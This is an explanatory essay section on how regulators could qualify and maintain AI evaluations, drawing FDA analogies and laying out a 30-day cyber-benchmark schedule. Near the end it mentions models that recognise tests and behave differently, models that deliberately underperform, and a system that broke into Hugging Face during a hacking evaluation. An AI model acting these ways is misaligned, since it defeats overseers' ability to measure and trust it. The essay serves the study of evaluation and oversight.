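A regulator could qualify the procedure for making a test instead of each set of questions. At a meeting in February 2026, Tala Fakhouri of the research company Parexel proposed something similar for drug development tools. Under the proposal, described in Friends of Cancer Research's *Meeting Recap*, the FDA would validate a measurement method separately from its use in a particular disease, so that many drug programmes could use it. The same principle already lets American flu vaccine manufacturers change the strains each year without repeating the trials that first showed their vaccines worked.

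For AI, the qualified procedure would cover how experts write the questions, how others check them and how the harness scores the answers. New question sets would still vary in difficulty. If a model scores around 80%, its scores on two 200-question sets could differ by eight points by chance (2 × √(2 × 0.16/200) = 0.08). The test's owner would run several frozen models on both sets and adjust scores for the difference in difficulty.

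Writing and checking the questions takes a lot of work. To select the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. If each review took an hour, the reviews would have taken one person nearly three years of full-time work. Many faults still got through. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write in private and trained reviewers grade, though it admits these take a lot of resources. More frequent testing also uses up sealed questions sooner.

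### Planned changes and expiry dates

Since December 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI to submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

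For an AI test, such a plan could cover the grader as well as the tasks. The regulator might let the test's owner replace an AI grader with a newer one if the new grader agrees with experts on a stored set of responses at least as often as the old one did. A plan like this makes the first review longer, and it cannot cover developments that nobody expected. For example, a rule for replacing graders would not help if models began to work in teams.

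A regulator could also qualify a test provisionally. Similarly, under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour size, and require later trials to confirm the benefit. In the two-step route for the cyber benchmark, a high score could trigger extra safeguards from the first step, but a low score would not excuse a developer from the novice study until later.

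This caution would subject some harmless models to extra restrictions. Someone would also have to collect new evidence before each expiry date. With a one-year limit and 72 days between releases, each renewal would cover about five models from one developer. The regulator should decide in advance what happens if a renewal is late. The safest rule would keep high scores in effect after the expiry date, but not low ones.

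### Testing during training and after release

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI safety work at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants testing to start much earlier. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) compares current practice with testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line. Chip makers also measure at each step, so they can find a faulty step in time to act. AI evaluators could similarly test saved versions of a model during training, but they would need staff inside the companies, and Taylor says the NIST team had neither the funding nor the access for that.

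AI systems can do some of the extra work, such as drafting questions, reading long logs and looking for leaks, as GPT-5 did in OpenAI's audit. But people still have to check a sample of the results. In *SayDo*, two AI classifiers from different model families largely agreed on which runs showed suspicion of a test, but both could have made the same mistakes. In the third joint exercise of the International Network, AI graders disagreed with people on about a quarter of agents' actions.

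Monitoring a model after release can show whether a test predicted its behavior. If a model refused 98% of dangerous requests in testing but only 90% in real use, evaluators would know that the test no longer represented real requests. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST report AI 800-4, describes the obstacles to such monitoring, based on three workshops with more than 200 participants and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether its service is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has.

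Real conversations rarely come with a correct answer, so even measuring a simple error rate can require expensive human judgement. Logs may contain private information, and companies have little reason to share evidence of their own failures. Practitioners also disagree about how often to re-evaluate a system and what should trigger it. Most importantly, monitoring finds a problem only after people have started using the model. A developer can then withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

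### An evaluation in 30 days

Suppose a team gets access to a model 30 days before release, the maximum under the June 2026 executive order, and wants to run the cyber benchmark. It has 50 tasks and makes 20 attempts at each. At up to eight hours per attempt, the 1,000 attempts take at most 8,000 hours. With 100 running at once, the team finishes in just over three days. Most of the remaining time goes on checks:

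| Days | Work | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Record the model version and run frozen models to check the harness | Certified scores for the frozen models |
| 5–8 | Run the benchmark | Tasks that experts have checked and nobody has leaked |
| 9–14 | Look for broken tasks and compare the AI grader with experts | Rules for excluding tasks, and a grader tested on older models |
| 9–18 | A second laboratory repeats the test without seeing the first results | A shared protocol, and access to the model |
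| 15–21 | Look for signs that the model recognised the test, and try other tools and prompts | More realistic versions of some tasks, and records of real use |
| 22–26 | Repeat part of the test if the developer has changed the model | A rule for which changes require this |
| 27–30 | Calculate the uncertainty and report | A threshold supported by uplift studies, and a person responsible for the decision |

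Suppose the model scores 17% and, as in the earlier example, half of the variance in the results comes from differences between tasks. The uncertainty is then about 7.7 points at a coverage factor of 2, so the true value could be as high as 25%. Under the rule in the context-of-use statement, the developer has to run the novice study. The developer could skip it only if the model scored 13% or less.

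More attempts at each task would barely reduce the uncertainty, nearly all of which comes from having only 50 tasks. With 200 tasks, a model could score up to 16% and still skip the study, but the team can't write and check another 150 in the time it has. The precision of its estimate therefore depends mostly on how many tasks it had prepared before it received the model.

The novice study will not fit into the remaining days either. The team could have started one on an earlier version of the model, as Taylor's approach suggests. If that version gave novices substantial help, the final one probably does too. If it did not, the team still has to test the final version, which may be stronger. Until the study of the final version ends, the developer can delay the release or give the model only to vetted customers.

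### Whether checking can keep up

Taylor argues that AI's capabilities are growing faster than the capacity to check them. In one of Taylor's examples, from the summer of 2026, a system that used OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. Hugging Face detected the break-in five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Rao and colleagues quote a more pessimistic view from other researchers, that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year".

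There is some historical evidence that evaluation methods can outlast the systems they test. NIST scored speech recognition by word error rate for two decades while the software improved and the recordings became harder. Taylor also mentions mathematics, where anyone can check a formal proof by computer in minutes, however advanced the model that wrote it. These methods last because a person or program can recognise a correct result without knowing how the system produced it. The same applies to checking whether an attacker gained control of a test network.

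Tests of how a model chooses to behave are harder to keep valid than tests of skill because an AI model, unlike speech software, may behave differently when it recognises a test. A newer model may be better at recognising tests than the models on which researchers validated the method, so evaluators need to revalidate behavioural tests more often than tests of skill. Tests of skill can have this problem too, though, because a model could deliberately underperform on them.

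Taylor wants NIST to publish some of its tests, and responds to the concern that this would help people evade them by noting that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are public. The comparison supports publishing test methods, but not test questions. An encryption method stays secure after it is published, but SWE-bench Verified lost its value partly because models had been trained on its answers.

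Developers could also release models less often. With six months between releases instead of 72 days, they could probably run an uplift study on each model, though they still could not wait 52 months for a new method to qualify. They might keep training stronger models and using them internally, and a company that slowed down alone could lose customers to competitors.

A delay that depends on the test result would be less burdensome than slowing every release. In the 30-day example, the developer would have to wait only if the model scored above 13%, and only until the novice study was finished. Developers would have a reason to pay for more tasks in advance, since a model that scored 15% would be delayed if tested on 50 tasks but not if tested on 200.
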